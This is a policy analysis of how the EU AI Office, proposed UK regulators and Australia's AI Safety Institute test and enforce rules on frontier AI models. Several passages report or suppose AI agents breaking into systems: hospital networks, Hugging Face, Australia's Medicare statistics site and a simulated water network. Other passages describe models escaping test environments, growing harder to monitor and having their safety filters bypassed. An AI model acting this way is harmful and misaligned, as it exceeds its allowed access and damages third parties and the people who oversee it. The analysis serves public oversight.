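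Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They still have limits. Developers do not need the Office's approval before releasing a model. Full enforcement against models on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, though few of those models are still at the frontier. Under Article 93, the Commission can formally only request that a developer withdraw a model, though it backs the request with the threat of a fine.

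### The code of practice

The act describes developers' duties only briefly. For example, it requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how many tests to run or who should check the results. A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it has to write a safety framework, report to the Office on each model's risks and, in most cases, let outside experts test the model.

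Signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the act's requirements. Signing does not prove compliance, but the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

Parts of the code are vague too. Commitment 8 calls for developers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment. The report includes a detailed checklist because this commitment most needed clarification.

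### The scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and national authorities. Most are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. They serve for two years, and no more than three can come from any one country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", which it can send if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk but the Commission has not classified it that way. An alert needs the votes of a majority of the members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

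The panel started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts to monitor models during the year before it could enforce the rules. But ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) announced the panel's appointment only on 2 June 2026, ten months into that year.

The panel is not fully independent of the Office. In November, the Commission still listed the Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, as a panel member. He is advising the body that the panel is supposed to warn, although one member among 60 can't control an alert.

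### National authorities and the digital omnibus

Only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Responsibility for AI systems, the products that companies build on those models, is divided. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, changed this division on 27 July 2026.

The AI Office now supervises a system if one company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the underlying model, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a recruitment tool that a German firm builds on an American model. They also supervise systems in several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts, even where one company made both the system and the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor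 oversees the EU institutions' own use of AI.

The omnibus made several other changes:

- For the systems it supervises, the Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.
- It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the company with a €20 billion turnover, this comes to about €2.7 million a day.
- It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including any penalty.
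- If a national authority suspects that one of these systems breaks the rules and asks the Office to act, the Office has four months to say whether it will.
- The omnibus confirmed the 16-month delay to the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems and moved those for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

The inspection powers do not cover models themselves. The Office could search OpenAI's premises in the EU over a breach involving ChatGPT, but it would have to use Articles 91 to 93 for a breach involving the underlying model. It also cannot search premises outside the EU, such as a laboratory in San Francisco.

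### An incident, step by step

An American developer that knows its next model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that the model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The developer can then release the model in Europe without needing permission.

Three months later, an agent running on the model breaks into the computers of a hospital in Lyon. The developer first decides whether the incident is serious enough to report. The act requires a report "without undue delay", and a developer that has signed the code should send a first report on a serious cyberattack within five days. If the developer does not report the attack, the Office may learn of it from the hospital, a whistleblower or the press. A French authority can ask the Commission to act but cannot use the Commission's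 powers over the model itself.

The Office's staff can begin by talking with the developer in a "structured dialogue". If this does not settle the matter, the Commission sends a request for information under Article 91. The request must state the legal basis, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission might ask for the results of pre-release safety tests and for logs of the attack.

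The documents show that the developer never tested agents with open internet access. The Office consults the AI Board, which can advise against an evaluation but cannot veto it. The Office's staff or independent experts then test the model, which breaks into similar hospital networks in 30 of 100 attempts.

No law sets an acceptable rate. The Commission has to decide whether the result amounts to a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires such a concern before the Commission can demand that the developer reduce the risk. If the developer offers, for example, to block certain tools until a new monitoring system passes a second test, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Otherwise it can request the changes itself or, if they would not be enough, tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the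 model.

If the developer refuses, the Commission sends its preliminary findings, hears the developer's defence and decides on a fine. The developer can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The act sets no overall deadline for these steps, so the developer could have replaced the model by the time the case ends.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

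The first incidents happened before the Office had its powers. Foo (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about break-ins by their models, including the hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, before disclosing them publicly in July.

On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

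The Office called each letter a "simple request for information". For AI systems, the omnibus uses this phrase for a request that a company does not have to answer, though any answer must not be misleading. For models, the European Commission's *Article 91* does not let the developer decline. The developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

The Commission became more forceful in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

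The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed in October that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Both points come from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission had followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

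Legal experts disagree on whether the act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny, presumably because the models escaped during the developers' own tests, while most of the act is about products on the European market. If the act does not apply, the Office would have little power over some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

The duty to report is also unclear. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the act may not have required a report that OpenAI sent to the Commission. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", the Commission confirmed to Euractiv. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the law does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it.

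The Office has been preparing to test models too. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. In November the Office invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations", according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The name suggests testers working inside a developer. Hungary has proposed something similar for EU safety teams, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

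### What legal power adds

The incidents of summer 2026 show the main advantage of giving testers legal powers. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which documents to volunteer, and the Office decided that these were not enough. It could then send a request that the companies had to answer truthfully or risk a fine, whereas the British institute could only have asked again. But the public cannot see whether the answers were better, and the Commission still had questions in November.

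The Office can also use its legal power to reach companies that would never volunteer, because a developer must reply whether or not it wants free safety advice. The British and American centres have agreements with a handful of leading developers, whereas the Office wrote to more than 30 companies at once.

The second advantage is that a bad test result can lead to an order, whereas the British institute can only give advice. Regnier's warning about recalls may already make developers more careful, but it will lose its effect if the Commission never acts on it. Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders in November. Uuk reports that they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

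The same letter points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves report, such as how much computing power they used and how their tests went. Martino Lena adds that developers largely decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices so the Office could compare them across companies. Developers want to keep much of this control. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading companies are calling for industry-led safety standards.

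### Too few testers

The Office can check developers' claims only if it has people who know how to test models, and it has struggled to hire them. Transformer reported in 2025 that at least two of the Office's staff had left that year for the British institute. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least 200 people, which is more than the whole Office has now.

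Pay is part of the problem. The Commission pays its staff on fixed EU scales, so it can't easily raise salaries for one profession the way the British institute did with its technical allowance. EU salaries are exempt from national income tax, which narrows the gap with other public employers but not with AI companies.

The Office can partly work around the shortage by appointing independent experts for an evaluation under Article 92. But it still needs enough in-house expertise to choose good tests and notice when an expert or a developer is wrong. So far, money and freedom in hiring have done more for testing than legal powers have. The British institute has tested dozens of frontier models without such powers, while the Office does not appear to have published a test of any.

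### Pressure from Washington

Most frontier developers are American, and the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. Euronews (2026) described pressure from Washington to roll back the EU's digital rules. Unlike an independent agency, the Commission has to consider the risk of tariffs on European cars when deciding whether to recall an American model.

The Commission's record under another law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that such pressure does not always work. The Commission fined Elon Musk's X €120 million in December 2025 and then opened an investigation into the platform's chatbot, Grok. But the fine was small for a company of X's size, and withdrawing a model that thousands of European businesses use would be a much bigger step.

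Washington could also ask developers directly to withhold models from the EU, as it did with the British institute. A developer already selling the model in Europe would risk a fine for refusing access, but one that had not yet released it there could delay the release. In July, members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about American control over access to frontier models, White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

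### An office that also promotes AI

The Office has to enforce the rules and also help European companies build and use AI. The American budget office has the same conflict, and the digital omnibus shows both sides of it. The Commission proposed the omnibus partly to make the AI Act more "innovation-friendly", and the final law delayed the high-risk rules. But it also gave the Office the power to carry out inspections and impose daily penalties.

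Having one office both promote and regulate AI has a practical benefit, since staff who work with start-ups can tell their colleagues which rules cause needless paperwork. Few developers of frontier models are European, which reduces the conflict between the two jobs. The conflict would be stronger if the Office had to consider withdrawing a model made by Mistral, the French company that is one of Europe's main hopes in AI. The innovation and safety units are separate but answer to the same leadership.

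### Whether developers share less with a regulator

The most serious objection to the combined model is that developers will be less open with testers who can fine them, and there is some evidence for this. In May 2026, before the Office could compel anyone, Regnier said OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to the American radio station KFGO. The British institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by then. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and sees the new requests as a sign that it now expects developers to be ready.

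Other evidence points the other way. Both companies briefed the Commission on their incidents in July, days before it gained the power to fine them, and OpenAI may have filed a report that it was not required to file. The British institute's head start with Anthropic could also have come from its longer relationship with the company and its larger technical team. Companies can also withhold models from voluntary testers, as Anthropic did when it did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1.

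The Office could reduce the problem without giving up its powers. It could promise not to fine developers for flaws they report early and fix, while still fining those who conceal flaws. Air safety authorities use similar schemes to learn about pilots' mistakes. The Office could also let its safety unit give confidential advice before a release and have a separate team decide later whether to open a case. Developers would have to trust that separation, which is harder when both teams belong to the Commission.

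## The proposal for a separate UK regulator of frontier AI

The EU put testing and enforcement in one office. Britain's AI Security Institute does testing, but the country has no law on the safety of frontier models to enforce. Between July and November 2026, a research institute and two parliamentary committees called for a new regulator. The government has so far declined to create one, partly because it fears losing access to American models.

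### Three proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, published its proposal in July. It wants a regulator that can make developers hand over models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It praised the AI Security Institute's technical skill but called that body disconnected from regulatory action. No authority currently has to respond when the testers find a serious fault.

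The Joint Committee on Human Rights was more concerned with people AI has already harmed. In September it called for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. The regulator would cover the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*).

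The human rights committee particularly objected to developers passing their liability on to customers. For example, if a council buys software to screen housing applications and the software wrongly rejects disabled applicants more often than others, the council may have to pay compensation even though it could not inspect or change the underlying model. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

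The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It proposes a regulator of frontier AI, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could halt a model's training or release.

| | Ada Lovelace Institute | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would face new rules | AI developers | Developers and users of AI, both public and private | Mainly developers of frontier models |
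| Main concern | Test results that lead to no action | Discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of redress | Misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Main powers or rules | Compulsory access, release conditions and intervention | Bans, rules based on risk, and sanctions | Power to stop training or release |

Both proposals call for a regulator, but the two bodies would focus on different risks. The council's housing software would be a typical case for the human rights committee's regulator, but a frontier regulator would probably ignore it. If a model escaped from its developer's test environment, a regulator designed around individual rights might notice too late, because nobody would have sold the model or used it to make decisions about people. One body could handle both cases, but it would need discrimination lawyers as well as hacking experts, and a scandal in either field could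 distract it from the other.

### The business committee's ten gaps

Five of the ten gaps the business committee found concern the period before a model's release. Britain has not defined acceptable harm or set a level of risk at which somebody must act. No authority can demand access to a model, have a developer's safety claims checked independently or require evidence of safety before public release. The committee also found too few controls on how companies train and contain their models and use them internally. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing and development, so a regulator that could act only at release would have missed them.

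Two more gaps are that no regulator can restrict or halt a model's deployment and that the safeguards for irreversible releases are insufficient. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The last three gaps are the absence of compulsory incident reporting, poor arrangements for liability and redress, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

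Parliament could fill some of these gaps without a new body. For example, courts could apply new liability rules, and employment tribunals could protect whistleblowers. But stopping a release requires somebody to judge technical evidence first, sometimes within days, and courts are badly suited to that.

The committee doesn't expect a regulator to be enough. It suggests combining targeted rules with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also argues that regulation would help the economy, because people will not adopt AI they distrust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise annual growth in labour productivity by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. These estimates do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

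The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October, when former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Current representatives of four large developers, the AI Security Institute and government officials gave evidence the same day. The committee agreed its report four weeks later. Although it had also heard relevant evidence in the spring, it had little time to design a regulator.

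### Why the tester and the enforcer might be separate

Keeping the regulator separate from the AI Security Institute is meant to keep developers open with testers who cannot punish them. The institute could keep giving advice, and the regulator would take the unpopular decisions.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, supports the first half of this arrangement. Its paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the testers an independent, non-regulatory body at arm's length from ministers. The body would improve evaluation methods, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices. Independence would also protect the testers from a minister who disliked their results, a protection the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal does not clearly offer.

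Separation also makes enforcement easier to challenge. Today a developer cannot appeal against the testers' advice because it has no legal effect, though ministers can still press the company in private. A regulator would have to identify the rule it was applying, give its reasons and defend them in court. People worried about a model could also challenge the regulator if it failed to carry out a duty set by Parliament.

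But separating the testers from the regulator protects candour only if the testers can keep some of what developers tell them confidential. If every result goes to the regulator, developers will treat the testers as part of it. But a regulator that receives no results has to repeat the tests or rely on the developer's own account. A workable compromise would be for the testers to keep their informal advice on an early version confidential and send the regulator the results of one formal test on the version meant for release. They would also need a duty to report any immediate danger, whenever they found it.

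### One model, two verdicts

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in three weeks. The AI Security Institute tests it with the safety filters off, and the model takes control of a simulated water company's network in 12 of 20 attempts. The institute's staff also find a way around the filters within a day. In the developer's own tests, the model succeeded only once in 20 attempts. Both results can be correct, because the developer gave the model less computing power per attempt. The developer believes that filters and customer checks will stop any misuse.

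Under voluntary testing, the institute sends its findings to the developer and suggests giving only vetted companies access to the model. The developer blocks the method testers used to get around the filters, but rejects the restriction and releases the model on schedule. The institute can warn ministers, who can have the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) alert water companies, but the public may never hear of the disagreement.

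A regulator with the proposed powers could begin by demanding the developer's evidence. The developer argues that criminals could not afford as much computing power as the testers used. The regulator orders a repeat of the test with the lower limit on computing power, and an independent expert watches. The model succeeds in 8 of 20 attempts, which suggests that the earlier result of 1 in 20 came from poor testing by the developer. The regulator allows release to vetted companies for 60 days while the developer improves its filters. The developer can appeal.

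If the model had succeeded only once in the repeat, the regulator might have allowed the release with extra monitoring. The process can therefore settle a factual dispute in the developer's favour. It must also produce an answer by a deadline, whereas under voluntary testing the disagreement can continue until the developer releases the model.

The regulator would still need to know what success rate is too high, and the business committee puts missing thresholds first in its list. If Parliament wrote an exact number into an act, the number would soon be out of date. If it required only "reasonable" safety, the regulator and the developer's lawyers would argue about what that meant in every case. Parliament could instead define the kinds of harm it wants to prevent and let ministers update the thresholds with its approval.

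In the example, the developer can still release the model in the United States on the original date. An attacker there could use it against a British water company before the company's own security staff could use it to look for weaknesses.

### The case against a second body

The regulator would need its own technical staff. If it relied entirely on the AI Security Institute, it could not tell when the testers were wrong, and nobody would really be checking the government's evidence. At the top salary the institute has advertised, 30 specialists would cost under £5 million a year before overheads, which is not much for a government. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them. Many would probably come from the institute, which could leave the country with two teams that were both too small.

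Creating a regulator also takes time. Parliament gave the job of enforcing the Online Safety Act to Ofcom, an existing regulator with experienced staff. Even so, ministers introduced the bill in March 2022, and Ofcom could not enforce the first main duties until March 2025. A new body might take longer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, cites the AI Security Institute's finding that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it would double seven times in three years. A law could cope with this by leaving technical details to the regulator, but that would give an unelected body a lot of discretion.

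Two bodies can also blame each other for a failure. If a model that passed the formal test later helped someone attack a hospital, the regulator could say the testers missed the danger, and the testers could reply that they only measured what the regulator asked for. Britain had a similar problem when the bank Northern Rock collapsed in 2007. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority shared responsibility, and MPs complained that nobody was clearly in charge. A law could reduce this risk by making the regulator answerable for the final decision and the testers for the quality of their measurements.

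The regulator's limited reach is a more serious problem, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. An order to halt training in California would be hard to enforce. A British regulator could do more about Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its owner is American. The regulator could do least about Chinese open-weight models.

Foreign companies do sometimes change their products for Britain. In October Narayan, the AI minister, boasted that the government had stood up to "the richest man in the world", meaning Elon Musk, over the use of AI to create intimate images without consent, and had its position upheld. Restricting one feature is a much smaller concession than postponing a company's best model, and the American government had not told Musk's company to resist. Still, the case is evidence that British law can have some effect on an American developer.

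*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026), citing The Guardian, reports that officials fear the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if the UK created a new regulator. This fear is reasonable because early access depends on companies and a White House that both dislike foreign rules. But voluntary testing hasn't guaranteed access either. *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. In September 2026, the White House interrupted the institute's access, even though Britain had no frontier regulator at the time.

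### A new agency or the existing regulators

The dispute over whether to create a specialist agency is older than frontier models. Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, made the best-known case for one in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Tutt argued that complex algorithms resemble medicines because people often cannot explain how they work, and because the harm may be spread over many people and hard to trace. Courts usually act after the damage, one case at a time, while an agency could gather scarce experts in one place and act earlier.

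Tutt's agency would have had the power to classify algorithms by risk and set performance standards for them, require companies to disclose information about them, and make the most dangerous ones wait for approval before sale. Classification, standards and disclosure rules involve far less intervention than a medicines regulator normally uses, so people can support a new agency without supporting licences for all AI.

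The comparison with medicines works less well for general-purpose models. The FDA approves a drug with a fixed composition for particular illnesses, and a company can test it on patients with those illnesses. A frontier model has no single purpose, and its developer may change it every few weeks. A regulator could test a model for a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but it could not approve every use.

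The opposite view was also well established by then. In 2016 a panel of researchers convened by Stanford University argued that regulating "AI" in general would be a mistake, since the term has no clear definition and the risks differ between fields. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI reached a similar conclusion for Britain and preferred to leave regulation to existing regulators. One advantage of this approach is that a hospital can deal with one set of inspectors instead of two.

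The government's 2023 white paper turned this into policy. It proposed regulating how people use AI, on the grounds that the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A chatbot that handles complaints for a clothes shop, for example, does not need the same rules as one that helps diagnose patients. Ministers also feared that a new regulator covering all sectors would confuse companies and conflict with existing regulators. In May 2026 Narayan still described "robust regulation at the point of use" as one of the government's three main measures for responsible AI, along with the AI Security Institute and a private assurance industry.

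Support for this approach has weakened in Parliament. In 2024 the Commons science committee still thought dividing regulation by sector was right, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators lacked powers, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. In June 2026 Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords that regulation across sectors was only a matter of time. She compared AI to electricity, railways and nuclear power, all of which needed regulation (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

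Her comparison also suggests how the two approaches could fit together. Britain's energy regulator oversees the companies that supply electricity but does not inspect every factory that uses it. Similarly, a small frontier regulator could deal with dangers that come from a model itself, while the medicines agency and the financial regulator continued to judge products in their own fields. This answers much of the white paper's objection to a body covering all sectors, but it does little to address the human rights committee's complaint that existing regulators leave gaps between them.

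### The bill that never came

Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes the last Conservative government's conditions for legislating on AI. Ministers would do so if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, they lacked confidence that all relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures, and they had found a targeted remedy. The events of 2026 make several of these conditions easier to meet, especially the one on voluntary measures. People still dispute whether a British law would be an effective remedy.

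Labour went further before it won the 2024 election, promising in its manifesto "binding regulation" on a handful of companies (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). Parker, who works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that the public wants stricter rules than the government does. In 2025 the institute thought a draft bill might appear by April or May 2026 if ministers began a consultation that October, according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*. Keir Starmer's government never introduced the bill, and Burnham replaced him in July 2026.

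The summer's incidents revived the question. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering legal requirements. She also asked what companies had to report after an incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Narayan's written statement to Parliament three days later announced neither an AI bill nor a regulator. He listed £115 million for AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, new NCSC advice, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. That bill requires essential services such as hospitals and power companies to manage cyber threats, including those from AI. It mostly places duties on possible victims, whereas the proposed regulator would place them on developers.

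Narayan's statement supports the case for a regulator more than he may have intended. He said existing best practice would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. If so, some of the world's most capable developers, and the government's own testers, knew or could have known what to do and did not do it. He also said the affected organisations had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards. Stronger defences for victims are useful, but on this account the failure started with the people running the models.

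On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, Narayan recalled that early factory laws had achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate in 1833, with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used this example to praise institutions with expertise, including the AI Security Institute. Unlike the factory inspectors, who had a legal right to enter mills, the institute has no legal right to enter AI companies.

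Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling in October to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. On 27 November the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told Parliament that AI would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. An international approach would suit a technology that crosses borders, and common rules would give developers less reason to avoid Britain. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, so any principles all its members accept may be too general to settle a dispute over one model.

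Reynolds went further on 6 December, telling the BBC that compulsory testing would be counter-productive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, and that no single country could pass such a law. *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he defended the existing division of work between regulators. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he also said removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

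Reynolds is right that a British law would not remove the risks. The claim that no single country could pass such a law is harder to accept because, as Byrne replied, Parliament can set conditions for products sold in Britain. Reynolds's real argument is that the drawbacks would be too great. That depends on whether developers would give up British customers to avoid a test that several already take voluntarily. Constantin reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called days earlier for testing before release to become the norm.

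Waiting for international principles would also delay enforcement. If ministers introduced a bill at the start of 2028, after Britain's G20 presidency, and it moved at the pace of the Online Safety Act, a regulator could not enforce its first duties until 2031.

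## Australia's institute and countries without leading AI developers

Australia has no frontier AI developer and much less bargaining power than Britain, where Google DeepMind is based. Britain's AI Security Institute usually gets access to the leading American models before release. Australia still announced its own AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, with about A$7.5 million a year and no legal powers, and left regulation to existing authorities. Less than a year later, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, Australia decided that it also needed a new regulator.

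### An adviser to existing regulators

Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the institute replaced an advisory body the Australian government had announced in 2024 to work on mandatory guardrails for AI. Under the National AI Plan of December 2025, existing regulators stay responsible for AI in their own fields. For example, the Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees AI in medical device software, and ordinary consumer law applies to AI products. Regulators are to report gaps in the law to the institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. Britain's 2023 white paper gave officials a similar task, but they had no testers of their own.

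Ministers described the institute's role more boldly than their department did. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Three months later, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) that the institute was not a compliance or enforcement body and had no statutory powers. In practice, it can only help a regulator that decides to act.

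The institute is formally a branch of one division in the industry department, though Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said it would be "in the heart of government". The department advertised for a branch head at the lowest grade of the senior executive service, much as Britain did for the Office for AI in 2018. The job went to Kate Conroy, who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI.

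The branch has four teams. Suppose a popular chatbot starts giving Australians dangerous advice about medicine doses. The Emerging AI Risks team would look for a pattern in the complaints. The Technical AI Safety Evaluation team would ask the underlying model a few hundred medical questions and count the dangerous answers. The AI Risk Advisory team would suggest precautions to the agencies involved, and the AI Regulatory Engagement team would record what each regulator did about them. If the medicines and consumer regulators each thought the other was responsible for the chatbot, the institute could tell ministers but could not order either regulator to act.

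The institute would not warn the public directly either, because it offers no public advisory service. The National AI Centre, a separate body in the same department, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses and the public.

### Money and results

The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Both figures appear in the department's briefing and in a table published by the Parliament of Australia. News reports usually give the four-year figure as A$29.9 million. The institute had A$3.5 million for its first financial year, according to Dudley-Nicholson.

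| Country | Approximate budget per year |
|---|---|
| Britain | A$120 million |
| Singapore | A$11 million |
| Canada | A$10 million |
| Australia | A$7.5 million |

The British figure comes from Dudley-Nicholson and the Singaporean one from *Red warning light*, an article by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The Canadian figure is an average over five years and the Australian one an average over four. Britain has about two and a half times as many people as Australia but spends 16 times as much. Singapore also spends more than Australia, though it has fewer people than either New South Wales or Victoria.

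If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year in pay and overheads, A$7.5 million would cover 30 people for a year and leave nothing for computing power. Australia's institute may also struggle to recruit them, because the department planned to hire through normal public service procedures, whereas Britain's institute got permission to pay a technical allowance.

The department expected in-house testing of frontier models to begin by 30 April 2026. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists in-house technical specialists, memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, and two technical partners. The partners are the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also handles cybersecurity, and CSIRO, the national science agency. The institute does not appear to have published a frontier model test of its own.

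Its first publication came out in August 2026. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a study the department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, on what can go wrong when different organisations' AI agents deal with one another. For instance, a company's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's agent, and neither company would control the whole exchange. The subject was sensible for a small institute because Australian businesses will face this problem no matter who builds the models.

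### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages.

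OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Its staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and ministers considered the damage minor. But the breach reflects poorly on the institute's first year. One of the institute's jobs was to make sure that government overlooked no AI risk, yet another agency investigated the breach for several days without telling it. Most of the blame lies with OpenAI, which took months to report the breach, and Services Australia, which treated it as an ordinary security flaw. The Department of the Prime Minister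 and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* concluded that the government's procedures suited malicious hacking but not a novel incident like this one.

Testing models before release would probably not have prevented the breach. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so an institute that had tested OpenAI's public products would have learned little about it. A duty to report incidents quickly would have helped more, and PM&C recommended that the government consider one.

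On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new AI safety regulator. It would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks and tell the government promptly when a model misbehaves. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that they would also need independent evaluations of their models. The regulator would work with the institute but remain separate from it. British MPs proposed a similar arrangement the same month.

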